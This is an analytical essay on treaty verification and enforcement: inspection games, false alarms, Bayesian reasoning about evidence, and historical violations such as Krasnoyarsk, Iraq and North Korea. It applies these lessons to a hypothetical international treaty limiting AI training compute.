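Earnhart and Friesen's finding that certainty and severity strengthen each other seems more reliable than their finding that weak enforcement backfires. They used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they replaced it with a very small number where no recent sanction existed. The estimates for weak enforcement may depend partly on that choice. The plants also released, on average, less than a third of what their permits allowed, so many of the changes were among plants that were already complying.

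### Inspections without penalties

Earnhart and Friesen also measured certainty by the number of inspections, as earlier researchers had done. With that measure, neither certainty nor severity had a detectable effect. The likely reason is that chemical plants have to report their own discharges every month, so regulators can learn of a violation without visiting, and they often take no action that costs the plant money. Managers are mostly unsure whether the regulator will respond, and an extra inspection may hardly change that probability.

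Workplace safety inspections in the United States show a similar pattern. Wayne Gray and John Scholz found that injuries fell after inspections that led to a penalty, but not after inspections in general. This differs from the research on street crime, perhaps because an inspector's visit, unlike an arrest, does little harm unless a penalty follows. Governments are probably more like firms in this respect, so detection would deter them mainly if they expected someone to act on it.

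### Cartels

Members of a price-fixing cartel have more reason than most violators to think carefully, because they are making a secret agreement with competitors who could betray them. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made it easier for the first member that confessed to escape prosecution. The economist Nathan Miller reported in 2009 that the number of cartels the department discovered rose soon afterwards and then fell below its earlier level. He interpreted the rise as a sign of better detection and the fall as a sign that firms were being deterred from forming cartels. Discoveries could also have fallen because the remaining cartels had learned to hide better. The evidence for deterrence is therefore indirect, since nobody can count the cartels that go undiscovered.

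The policy waives one firm's penalty to make punishment more certain for the others. Detection in this case depends on severity. A firm confesses out of fear that another member will confess first, so the policy would not work if the penalty were small.

A compute treaty could similarly offer protection to the companies and engineers a government needs for a secret training run if they report it. They would be taking a greater risk than a cartel member who reports, because the Department of Justice can keep a promise not to prosecute, but treaty parties abroad cannot easily protect an engineer who still lives in the cheating country.

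## Inspection games, where the inspector also chooses

An inspectorate that finds nothing for ten years will have trouble defending its budget. If its budget shrinks, cheating becomes safer and some government may start to cheat. Becker's model leaves out this feedback because his offender faces a fixed probability of punishment. Treaty inspectors can look more often when they expect cheating and less often when they don't. Game theorists call this kind of interaction an *inspection game*.

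### Two choices each

Suppose that once a year a government decides whether to violate a treaty, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Neither knows what the other will do. The government gains 100 from a violation if the inspector doesn't inspect. An inspection always finds and stops any violation, and the government then incurs a penalty of 100. The inspector loses 10 by inspecting and 100 by missing a violation.

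| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Government violates** | Government −100, inspector −10 | Government +100, inspector −100 |
| **Government complies** | Government 0, inspector −10 | Both 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the government complies. Inspections then waste money, so the inspector stops. The government then starts violating, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at random and neither could do better by changing only its own probabilities.

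Each side's probabilities must leave the other side undecided, since a side that clearly preferred one option would always take it. If the inspector inspects with probability q, the government's average gain from violating is

100(1 − q) − 100q

The government gains nothing by complying, so it is indifferent between complying and violating when q is 50 per cent. If it violates with probability v, the inspector loses 100v on average by not inspecting and 10 by inspecting, so the inspector is indifferent when v is 10 per cent.

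Raising the penalty changes the government's calculation, so q must also change to keep the government undecided. The penalty does not appear in the inspector's calculation, so v stays the same.

| Penalty | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation | Chance of a violation that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 300 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 900 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Making the penalty nine times as heavy leaves the number of violations unchanged and nearly doubles the number that go undetected. The inspector is no better off, because the harm from the extra undetected violations exactly offsets the savings from fewer inspections.

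### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to accuse Becker and the economists who followed him of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", named after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. A driver who wants to speed can't treat the police as a probability, like the chance of rain, because the police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier fine may reduce speeding at first, but argues that once the police notice, they patrol less, and speeding returns to its old level.

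Rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason, since in Tsebelis's model they also reduce enforcement and leave the rate of violation unchanged. He advises changing the inspector's payoffs instead. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection to 5 halves the chance of violation to 5 per cent, even though the inspector still inspects half the time. Doubling the inspector's loss from a missed violation has the same effect. For a treaty, this would mean making inspections cheap and giving the inspectorate strong reasons not to miss violations.

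As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review in which Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. This is weak support, because research could also fail to confirm deterrence if penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure. But the later studies of individual offenders don't refute him. The pardoned Italian prisoners, for example, all faced the same police, so that study measured how people respond to a penalty when enforcement stays constant, and Tsebelis does not dispute that they respond. A proper test would have to measure whether police enforce the law less after a legislature raises penalties.

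Severity matters up to a point even in Tsebelis's own model. Discussing economic sanctions, he notes that if the penalty is smaller than the target's gain from the violation, the target will always violate. Raising the penalty above that gain therefore makes a large difference, and only increases beyond that point are useless.

### Can the inspector commit in advance?

The result depends on the inspector being free to change its mind. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it no longer holds when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the inspector announces that it will inspect 51 per cent of the time, and the government believes it. The government would now lose 2 on average by violating, so it complies. The inspector loses 5.1 a year instead of 10, and there are no violations. With a penalty of 900, the inspector could announce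 11 per cent and lose only 1.1, so Becker's case for severity holds again.

Tsebelis argued that his result survives when one side moves first, because police who face a law-abiding public will want to cut back on enforcement. They probably will, but that only shows that a promise to maintain enforcement is hard to keep. The promise would still deter crime if police kept it.

Michael Maschler, one of several game theorists who studied inspections for a nuclear test ban in the 1960s, showed that an inspector gains by openly committing to a strategy. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects that a sensible government would not keep a promise that had become harmful to it unless forced to. A treaty can commit a government to inspections by setting a fixed schedule, creating a permanent agency with its own budget, or using sensors that run all the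 time. It is much harder to commit a government to making accusations or imposing penalties.

Repeating the game may also help. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler 2012) lists several replies to Tsebelis, including William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook's argument that the result might change with more rounds or players. In the example, an inspector that skipped a year of promised inspections would save 5.1. If the government noticed and both sides went back to the mixed equilibrium, the inspector's yearly loss would be 10 instead of 5.1 from then on. An inspector that cares about the next few years would keep its promise. This works only if the government can observe how often inspections happen, which is easy when inspectors arrive at the gate and much harder when they monitor by satellite.

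### Other costs and other players

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that even when both sides choose simultaneously, Tsebelis's result requires a choice between separate policies, such as inspecting or staying away, and small changes in payoffs. Real inspectorates can usually do a little more or a little less, and the last few inspections tend to cost more than the first. Suppose that inspecting with probability q costs 10q², so each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. With a penalty of 100, the inspector still inspects half the time and the government still violates 10 per cent of the time. At a penalty of 300 the chance of violation falls to 5 per cent, and at 900 to 2 per cent. The heavier penalty lets the inspector make only its cheapest inspections, which are worthwhile even when violations are rare.

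Large changes in payoffs can remove the mixed equilibrium. If the other parties paid the government more than 100 a year for complying, it would comply even without inspections.

A third player makes the outcome harder to predict. In Spengler's game, a briber decides whether to pay an official, the official decides whether to return the favour, and an inspector decides whether to investigate. Heavier penalties for officials who return the favour reduce completed corruption, but heavier penalties for bribers increase the number of bribes that succeed, even though they may reduce the number paid. The briber's penalty doesn't change the inspection rate that keeps the official undecided, so bribers will keep taking the risk only if officials return the favour more often. Buying smuggled chips is similar because the buyer pays a supplier who may not deliver. If Spengler's result carries over,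 parties to a compute treaty would do better to threaten suppliers with heavier penalties than to threaten buyers.

Given these replies, Tsebelis is probably wrong that penalties have no effect at all on violations, but his warning about inspectors still seems sound. Severe penalties give a treaty's members an excuse to cut back on inspections, so there is good reason to settle the inspection schedule and its funding at the start.

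### Inspections that miss things

The example assumes that every inspection finds the violation. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, drops this assumption and asks what can sustain an arms control agreement when verification is imperfect and no outside authority enforces it. One of the paradoxes he derives is that the better the verification technology, the less often an inspector will use it.

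In the example, with a penalty of 100, the government is indifferent between complying and violating when its chance of being caught is 50 per cent. To reach that figure, the inspector has to inspect 62.5 per cent of the time if inspections find 80 per cent of violations, but only 50 per cent of the time if they find every violation. The chance of violation also falls, from 12.5 to 10 per cent, because each inspection is worth more to the inspector. A drop in inspections therefore does not always mean that a treaty is decaying.

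Poor technology also gives severity a role that it lacks in Tsebelis's game. Suppose an inspection finds only 40 per cent of violations. With a penalty of 100, the government gains 20 on average by violating even if inspectors come every time, so it always violates. If the penalty rises to 300, a 25 per cent chance of being caught makes the government indifferent between violating and complying, and the chance of violation falls from 100 to 25 per cent. A still higher penalty would not reduce violations further unless the inspector could commit in advance or its costs rose with effort.

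### Three kinds of rival

Inspectors usually get evidence of varying strength rather than a clear finding, so somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. A lower threshold leads to more violators being caught but also to more false accusations. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studies this choice for a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. One country, Blue, uses tremors to estimate the size of a test by its rival, Red, and challenges Red if the estimate is above some threshold.

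Blue does not know which of three types its rival, Red, is. A *violator* will cheat however good the verification is, a *complier* will keep the treaty even if nobody checks, and a *deterrable* Red would like to cheat but will comply if the risk of a challenge is high enough. False alarms weaken deterrence here too, as in Polinsky and Shavell's drink-driving example.

If Red is probably deterrable, Blue should choose the threshold that deters it with the fewest false alarms. Weissenberger advises leaving some margin, because a slight error in the wrong direction would lead a complying rival to violate. If Red is unlikely to be deterrable, the threshold will have little effect on its behaviour, so Blue should treat the chance of a violation as given and accuse when the evidence makes accusation worth the risk.

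Sometimes Blue does better not to check at all. Suppose that a treaty which Red keeps and Blue never questions is worth 100 to Blue, a false accusation cuts that to 50, and an unchallenged violation reduces it to zero. Suppose also that the threshold needed for deterrence produces a false accusation 20 per cent of the time. If Red is either deterrable or a complier, verification gets compliance from both and is worth

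0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90

Without verification, a complier still complies but a deterrable rival cheats, so the treaty's value falls from 100 by one for each percentage point of probability that Red is deterrable. Blue should use this threshold only if that probability is above 10 per cent. Below that, accepting whatever Red does is better than accusing an innocent partner one time in five. Blue would usually do better still with a stricter standard of proof. Weissenberger shows that ignoring the evidence completely is best only if challenging a real violation would not benefit Blue.

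He wrote when relations with the Soviet Union were improving and some American experts had begun to call for less verification. In his model, a higher chance that the rival is a complier justifies less verification. Under a compute treaty, a government that feared superintelligence would be a complier, while one that saw it as a route to dominance would be deterrable at best.

If Blue's threshold for a deterrable rival works, Red complies and every accusation Blue makes is false. Blue knows this, so it would then rather stop making accusations, which would remove the threat that made Red comply. Weissenberger therefore assumes that Blue must follow through on its original design, the same commitment inspectors need to escape Tsebelis's result.

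### When most alarms are false

The same problem appears in a milder form whenever violations are rare. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, ten of which are running forbidden training. Their test raises an alarm at 90 per cent of the violating sites and at 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It will produce

true alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

Only 9 of about 58 alarms, or 15 per cent, are true. There are 99 innocent sites for every guilty one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

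The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form is

odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the chance of an alarm if there is a violation divided by the chance of an alarm if there isn't. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15 per cent. The table applies the same test to other starting points.

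| Share of sites in violation | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

As O'Neill points out, two people can therefore look at the same evidence, reason correctly and disagree. An analyst who had thought a rival 10 per cent likely to cheat would now think it probably had, while a colleague who started at 1 per cent would still think it probably hadn't. Arguing about the sensor won't resolve their disagreement, because it comes from their different starting estimates.

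Whether to accuse also depends on the stakes. If accusing a real violator would prevent a loss of 25 and accusing an innocent government would cause a loss of 50, an accusation is worthwhile only when the chance of a violation is above two-thirds. A single alarm raises that chance only to 15 per cent. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the chance to 77 per cent. But two sensors may not be independent, since a site that draws an unusual amount of power for innocent reasons might set off both. Inspectors would do best to treat a first alarm as grounds for a closer look.

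### Better tests and murkier evidence

Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1981 that the government would seek verification provisions that kept ambiguity about Soviet compliance to a minimum. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong goal, because better verification can leave an inspector less sure what an alarm means.

He compares two tests in a game where the inspected country chooses whether to cheat and the observer chooses whether to accuse. The better test catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. The inspected country knows this and cheats much less.

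| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the country cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it cheated, after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

An alarm from the better test is stronger evidence of a violation, but because the test deters violations, the observer starts out much more confident that its rival is complying. After an alarm, it puts the chance of a violation at 50 per cent, the point of greatest uncertainty. The better test also gives an alarm less often (about 18 per cent of the time instead of 25, calculated from the table), and the absence of an alarm is now very reassuring. A government that judged its verification system by how confident it felt after an alarm would choose the worse test.

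Better tests do not always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved test lets the observer cut its false accusation rate from 24 to 10 per cent while catching almost the same share of violations. The observer becomes more cautious, and the chance of cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both countries prefer the new test, because false accusations hurt them both. That trade-off seems reasonable for a treaty on test explosions, but it would be a poor one for a treaty whose supporters believe a single violation could be fatal.

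O'Neill also applies his model to a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979, which looked like a nuclear test. Some analysts doubted that it was a test because the sea there was too rough for a convenient site. Others could reply that someone hiding a test would choose an unlikely site. In the model, the doubters are right at least about the direction of the effect. When cheating becomes harder, it also becomes less likely, and the observer should demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

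### What else the inspectors see

Inspections cost money and produce false alarms, but for governments the most serious drawback may be that inspectors also learn about things they weren't sent to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a country can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

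In their model, one state could arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring must reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build weapons of its own. If the least monitoring that satisfies the first requirement is more than the most that satisfies the second, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

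Coe and Vaynman show that without the security problem, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is close to perfect, a state that starts to arm under the agreement meets the same response as it would without one, so the agreement makes neither side less safe and saves both the cost of an arms race. This result is encouraging for a compute treaty, where the prize may be enormous. But it assumes that the other side can respond as quickly under the treaty as it could without it. A country that had dismantled its data centres and dispersed its researchers would need time to rebuild, which would give the violator a head start it would not have had in an open race.

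Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. It feared that intrusive inspections would help the United States, which was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow. Without those inspections, the United States could not be sure the programmes had stopped, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The result was a war over weapons that did not exist. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so protecting the regime may not have been its only reason for obstructing inspectors.

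Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Agreements with inspections came only when both sides thought they could safely admit inspectors. Governments sometimes complain of espionage when they dislike a treaty for other reasons, so the documents may overstate this concern. Even so, the kinds of weapons that states limited fit the theory well.

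Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to produce, easily mistaken for something civilian and kept near other secrets. Size is less of a problem for large AI data centres than their resemblance to civilian activity, because a chip that trains a forbidden model can also run a permitted one. Telling the two apart may require inspectors to look closely at what the chip is computing. That might expose little more than trade secrets at a commercial data centre, but it could reveal military plans at one that also served an intelligence agency.

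When inspection makes a government less secure, a heavier penalty has an advantage that does not appear in Becker's model. In the inspection game, a penalty of 100 deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is at least 50 per cent. If the most a government can safely show inspectors gives them a 40 per cent chance, a treaty with that penalty won't work. With a penalty of 300, a 25 per cent chance is enough, so the government can show them less. But the heavier penalty deters only if the other parties would really impose it.

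## What follows when a treaty violation is detected

Around 1960, the American debate about banning nuclear tests was mostly about how to detect secret ones. Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 RAND memorandum, that detection was not enough, because a government may cheat despite a high risk of being caught unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, repeated the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), where he warned about violators who expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

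Unlike the arrests that Nagin studied, detection in Iklé's account costs the violator little unless somebody makes it costly.

### What a violator might fear

Iklé considered four possible consequences of a detected violation. He expected little from world opinion. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his explanation that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short".

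The injured country might also react politically, for example with sanctions. Iklé thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up. The injured country usually has other plans that depend on good relations with the violator, and it may decide those plans matter more than a violation it can no longer prevent.

A military response might only restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty. If one country tests a bomb in secret, the other starts testing again too. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violator gains 100 if it goes undetected, and detection returns both countries to where they would have been without the treaty. A government that never valued the treaty loses nothing if it is caught, so even with a 90 per cent chance of detection it expects to gain 10.

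If the violator instead values the treaty at 40, perhaps because the treaty restrains a rival, it loses 40 when the violation is detected. Restoration then deters a risk-neutral government whenever the chance of detection is above about 71 per cent.

Iklé's last possibility was a response that goes beyond restoration. The injured country treats the violation as a sign of hostile intentions, gives up on negotiated limits and builds up its forces, so the violator may end up weaker than if it had complied. Iklé thought this was the most promising deterrent, but it requires what he called a "double sacrifice", because the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. According to Roberts, Iklé was pessimistic about this working in the Cold War.

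### Detection, attribution and response

Before governments punish a violation, they have to agree that it happened. *Attribution* is the chance that the other parties, once somebody has detected a violation, accept that it took place and that a particular government was responsible. The response probability has included this step so far, but governments can believe the evidence and still do nothing, so it helps to separate the two:

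certainty = detection × attribution × response

Suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations. The other parties accept the evidence in 60 per cent of those cases, and they impose a penalty in 30 per cent of the cases where they accept it. The certainty of a penalty is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16.2 per cent

so a violator escapes punishment about five times in six. The table shows the effect of improving one probability at a time. The last column gives the penalty needed to deter a risk-neutral violator who gains 100 and keeps it.

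| Change | Detection | Attribution | Response | Certainty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16.2% | 617 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 60% | 30% | 18.0% | 556 |
| More convincing evidence | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24.3% | 412 |
| More willingness to act | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32.4% | 309 |

Perfect detection adds less than two percentage points to the certainty of punishment, because detection was already close to its maximum. Doubling the chance of a response doubles that certainty and halves the penalty needed to deter a violation.

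Improving one of the three can change the others. When inspectors photograph a hidden site, other governments can examine the photographs, so attribution improves along with detection. An intercepted telephone call may reveal the same violation, but the government that intercepted it may refuse to share the recording for fear of exposing its methods.

Roberts describes several American accusations that failed to convince other governments. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but many friendly governments rejected these "Yellow Rain" allegations and concluded that American evidence was unreliable. The Clinton administration had similar trouble with its claims about Iranian weapons programmes and its claim that a pharmaceutical factory it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts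 adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Better evidence would not help much with such governments, since they would probably find another reason to stay out.

### Penalties that hurt the punisher

Governments have a stronger reason than juries to hold back from a harsh penalty, because it harms them too. Trade sanctions take customers away from their own exporters, and a military strike can start a war. When governments decide whether to punish a violation, it has already happened, and the main benefit of punishing it may be to discourage the next one.

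Suppose the chance of a response falls steadily as the penalty rises, from near certainty for a token penalty to zero for a penalty of 1,000. As before, the chance of detecting a violation is 90 per cent and the chance of attributing a detected violation is 60 per cent, so the other parties accept the evidence for 54 per cent of violations.

| Penalty threatened | Chance of a response | Expected penalty |
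|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 86 |
| 500 | 50% | 135 |
| 800 | 20% | 86 |
| 950 | 5% | 26 |

In an invented example, a threatened penalty of 800 has the same expected value as one of 200, and a penalty of 950 has a much lower expected value than either. A larger penalty has a lower expected value whenever the chance of a response falls proportionally faster than the penalty rises.

Some responses to a violation require almost no sacrifice from the punishing state because they are steps it already wanted to take, such as building a new missile. A potential violator will believe a threat to respond this way, but the threat deters it only if it thinks complying would prevent the missile from being built.

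### Managing violations instead of punishing them

Iklé was thinking about governments that cheat on purpose. In the 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists argued that most violations are not deliberate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this group the managerial school and quote two of its leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Members of the school argue that governments usually comply, and that when they don't, the cause is generally unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social and economic changes they could not control. They recommend clarifying the rules, helping governments that are struggling and making everyone's conduct easier to see.

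Chayes and Chayes also doubt that sanctions are fair or effective. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions mostly work against weak countries. Retaliation may set off further retaliation, which could do more damage than a minor violation. Ronald Mitchell, another member of the school, adds that if the other parties respond by breaking the treaty, they also hurt every country that complied.

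Chayes and Chayes argue that the likelihood of discovery deters deliberate violators even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefits of cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, likewise considers how verification affects both the value of evading a treaty and the chance of detection. A government that has to hide a weapon may be able to build only a few and test them rarely. But discovery alone does little to deter a government that can continue openly once others find out.

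Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but they think this is weak evidence about whether punishment matters. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She goes to concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less time to practise may have chosen easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect each other to break.

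A treaty under which governments do roughly what they would have done anyway is the equivalent of easy music. Downs and colleagues use *depth of cooperation* to mean how much a treaty requires governments to change what they do, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If either cheats, both return to high tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to abandon the treaty for ever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because as cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

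A simpler example shows how this works. Suppose a treaty is worth 20 a year to each country, and each counts a benefit next year as worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now, the rate Downs and colleagues use. Suspending the treaty for N years costs a violator

20 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^N)

If a country could gain 100 by cheating for a year, suspending the treaty for six years is just enough to deter it. If the other country responds to only half of violations, the suspension has to last 15 years. If the country could gain 400 by cheating, no suspension is long enough, because it would lose only 380 even if the treaty ended permanently.

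Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence against punishment, although this does not prove that punishment would make deep treaties work. A compute treaty like the MIRI draft would be deep, since it would forbid training at scales that companies already use. A threat to end the treaty would be unlikely to deter a government that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage by violating it.

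### Three violations

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four cases in which a government broke its disarmament obligations. The table covers all of them except German rearmament after the First World War.

| Violation | When others knew | What it cost the violator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | 1983, during construction | Six years of diplomatic pressure, with no penalty aimed at the radar | Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
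| Iraq's hidden weapons programmes | 1991, though important details emerged only in 1995 | Sanctions until 2003, air strikes in 1998, invasion in 2003 | Most undeclared weapons probably destroyed soon after the 1991 war, but nobody could confirm this until 2003 |
| North Korea's nuclear programme | Early 1990s | Sanctions, interrupted by offers of aid | Sixth nuclear test in 2017 |

The study covers only cases in which deterrence had already failed, so it can't show how often fear of a response prevents violations. It is more useful for understanding what governments do after they find a violation.

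### Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding a nationwide defence. In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but it pointed towards the horizon.

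Soviet leaders had expected the United States to find the radar and treat it as a technical violation. Former officials say the leaders rejected a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, because building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. Some American officials suspected that the radar was part of a plan for a nationwide missile defence.

For several years the American response was not much stronger than Moscow had expected. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations was full of quibbling about technical and legal trivia. In 1986 President Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general by announcing that he would continue the missile and missile-defence programmes he already supported, speed up work on a cruise missile, and stop observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty. The Soviet Union would have faced much of this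 even without the radar, so the response was hardly a penalty for building it. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance an essential condition for future agreements, but in December he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing.

The United States refused every compromise. The Soviet Union first offered to stop work on the radar if the Americans stopped building radars in Greenland and Britain. Later it offered to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions.

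The outcome partly supports Chayes and Chayes, since the Soviet Union gave up the radar after years of argument and almost no punishment. Their account of why governments break treaties fits less well, because the Politburo had approved the radar, and the commission the two countries set up for such disputes made no progress. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. One case is not enough to tell which mattered more, but persistence would probably have achieved less against a leader who wanted nothing from Washington.

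### Iraq

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. Two weeks later Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles but falsely denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. By August the Council had condemned it for serious violations.

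Iraq was punished severely, but the penalties were only loosely connected to its false declarations. The UN Security Council had imposed economic sanctions in August 1990 over the invasion of Kuwait, and it kept most of them until May 2003. The sanctions crippled the economy, and ordinary Iraqis suffered most. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for 70 hours in December 1998. The heaviest penalty, the 2003 invasion by a coalition led by the United States, came almost 12 years after the first false declaration.

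The pressure achieved a good deal. UN inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for nearly all of Iraq's Scud missiles. But the pressure did not persuade Iraq to cooperate fully, partly because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the regime feared what inspectors might reveal to the United States. Iraq also had little reason to think that telling the truth would end the sanctions, and a penalty gives a government a reason to confess only if confessing brings the penalty closer to an end. In 1995, after the official in charge of the weapons programmes defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons and had hoped to build a nuclear weapon quickly. The admission made inspectors wonder what else Iraq was hiding, and they searched harder.

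Agreement among the other parties weakened. In December 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iraq had given its inspectors the cooperation they needed. On the same day, the commission responsible for inspecting chemical and biological weapons and missiles reported new restrictions on its work. A year later China, France and Russia abstained when the Security Council voted to replace that commission. Koch and colleagues cite reports that Iraq had used bribes and business deals to win support, especially from France and Russia.

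### North Korea

Other governments knew by the early 1990s that North Korea was violating its nuclear obligations. The United States threatened sanctions, and its negotiator, Robert Gallucci, later gave the threat much of the credit for the 1994 agreement, under which North Korea would freeze its known plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. Koch and colleagues observe that the United States then moved from threats to inducements. North Korea went on to violate this agreement and later ones, and conceded even less than Iraq had. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and by September 2017 the country had carried out six.

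North Korea's leaders believed the survival of their regime was at stake, so a penalty would have had to be extremely severe to outweigh the gain. A military attack might have been severe enough, but Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. Other governments therefore had the most reason to avoid the penalties most likely to deter North Korea.

Koch and colleagues think differences in determination may best explain the outcomes. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about continuing than the other parties did about stopping it. The paper also concludes that treaties between two countries are easier to enforce than treaties among many. That would be encouraging for a compute treaty that began with the United States and China, but the conclusion rests on one success, Krasnoyarsk. The 1994 agreement with North Korea also had only two parties, and it failed.

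### Why some violators go unpunished

Some violations attract almost no attention. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must bring an inspection agreement into force within 18 months of signing the treaty. Kaplow reports in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that the average delay is nearly ten years. In 1995 only 55 per cent of members had a full agreement in force. The managerial explanation seems reasonable here, since a country with hardly any nuclear facilities has little to hide and little reason to hurry.

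Kaplow asks why governments punish some states that seek nuclear weapons and overlook others. He finds that a state is less likely to face sanctions or attacks on its nuclear facilities if the treaties it has joined suggest that it supports non-proliferation. This is surprising because several theories treat breaking a promise as worse than doing the same thing without having made one.

His explanation is that treaty membership reveals what a government wants. Joining one weak treaty reveals little, because almost any government would join it. A government that also accepts stricter treaties, which others avoid, looks more committed. If it later seeks nuclear weapons, other governments may think diplomacy or aid would be enough to change its mind. They may also think it would be less dangerous if it succeeded, for example because it seems less likely to pass the technology on.

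If Kaplow is right, a government that plans to cheat can make a response less likely by joining treaties first. But the pattern may have other causes. States that join many non-proliferation treaties may also be allies or trading partners of the countries that usually punish violations, and statistical studies cannot easily separate these influences.

Enforcement also depends on the violator's power and its distance from other members. Kaplow cites Daniela Donno's finding that regional organisations are less likely to enforce democratic standards against influential states. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's, since neither group felt threatened. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto penalties against themselves and their friends, as Russia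 did in 2017 to protect Syria after chemical attacks there.

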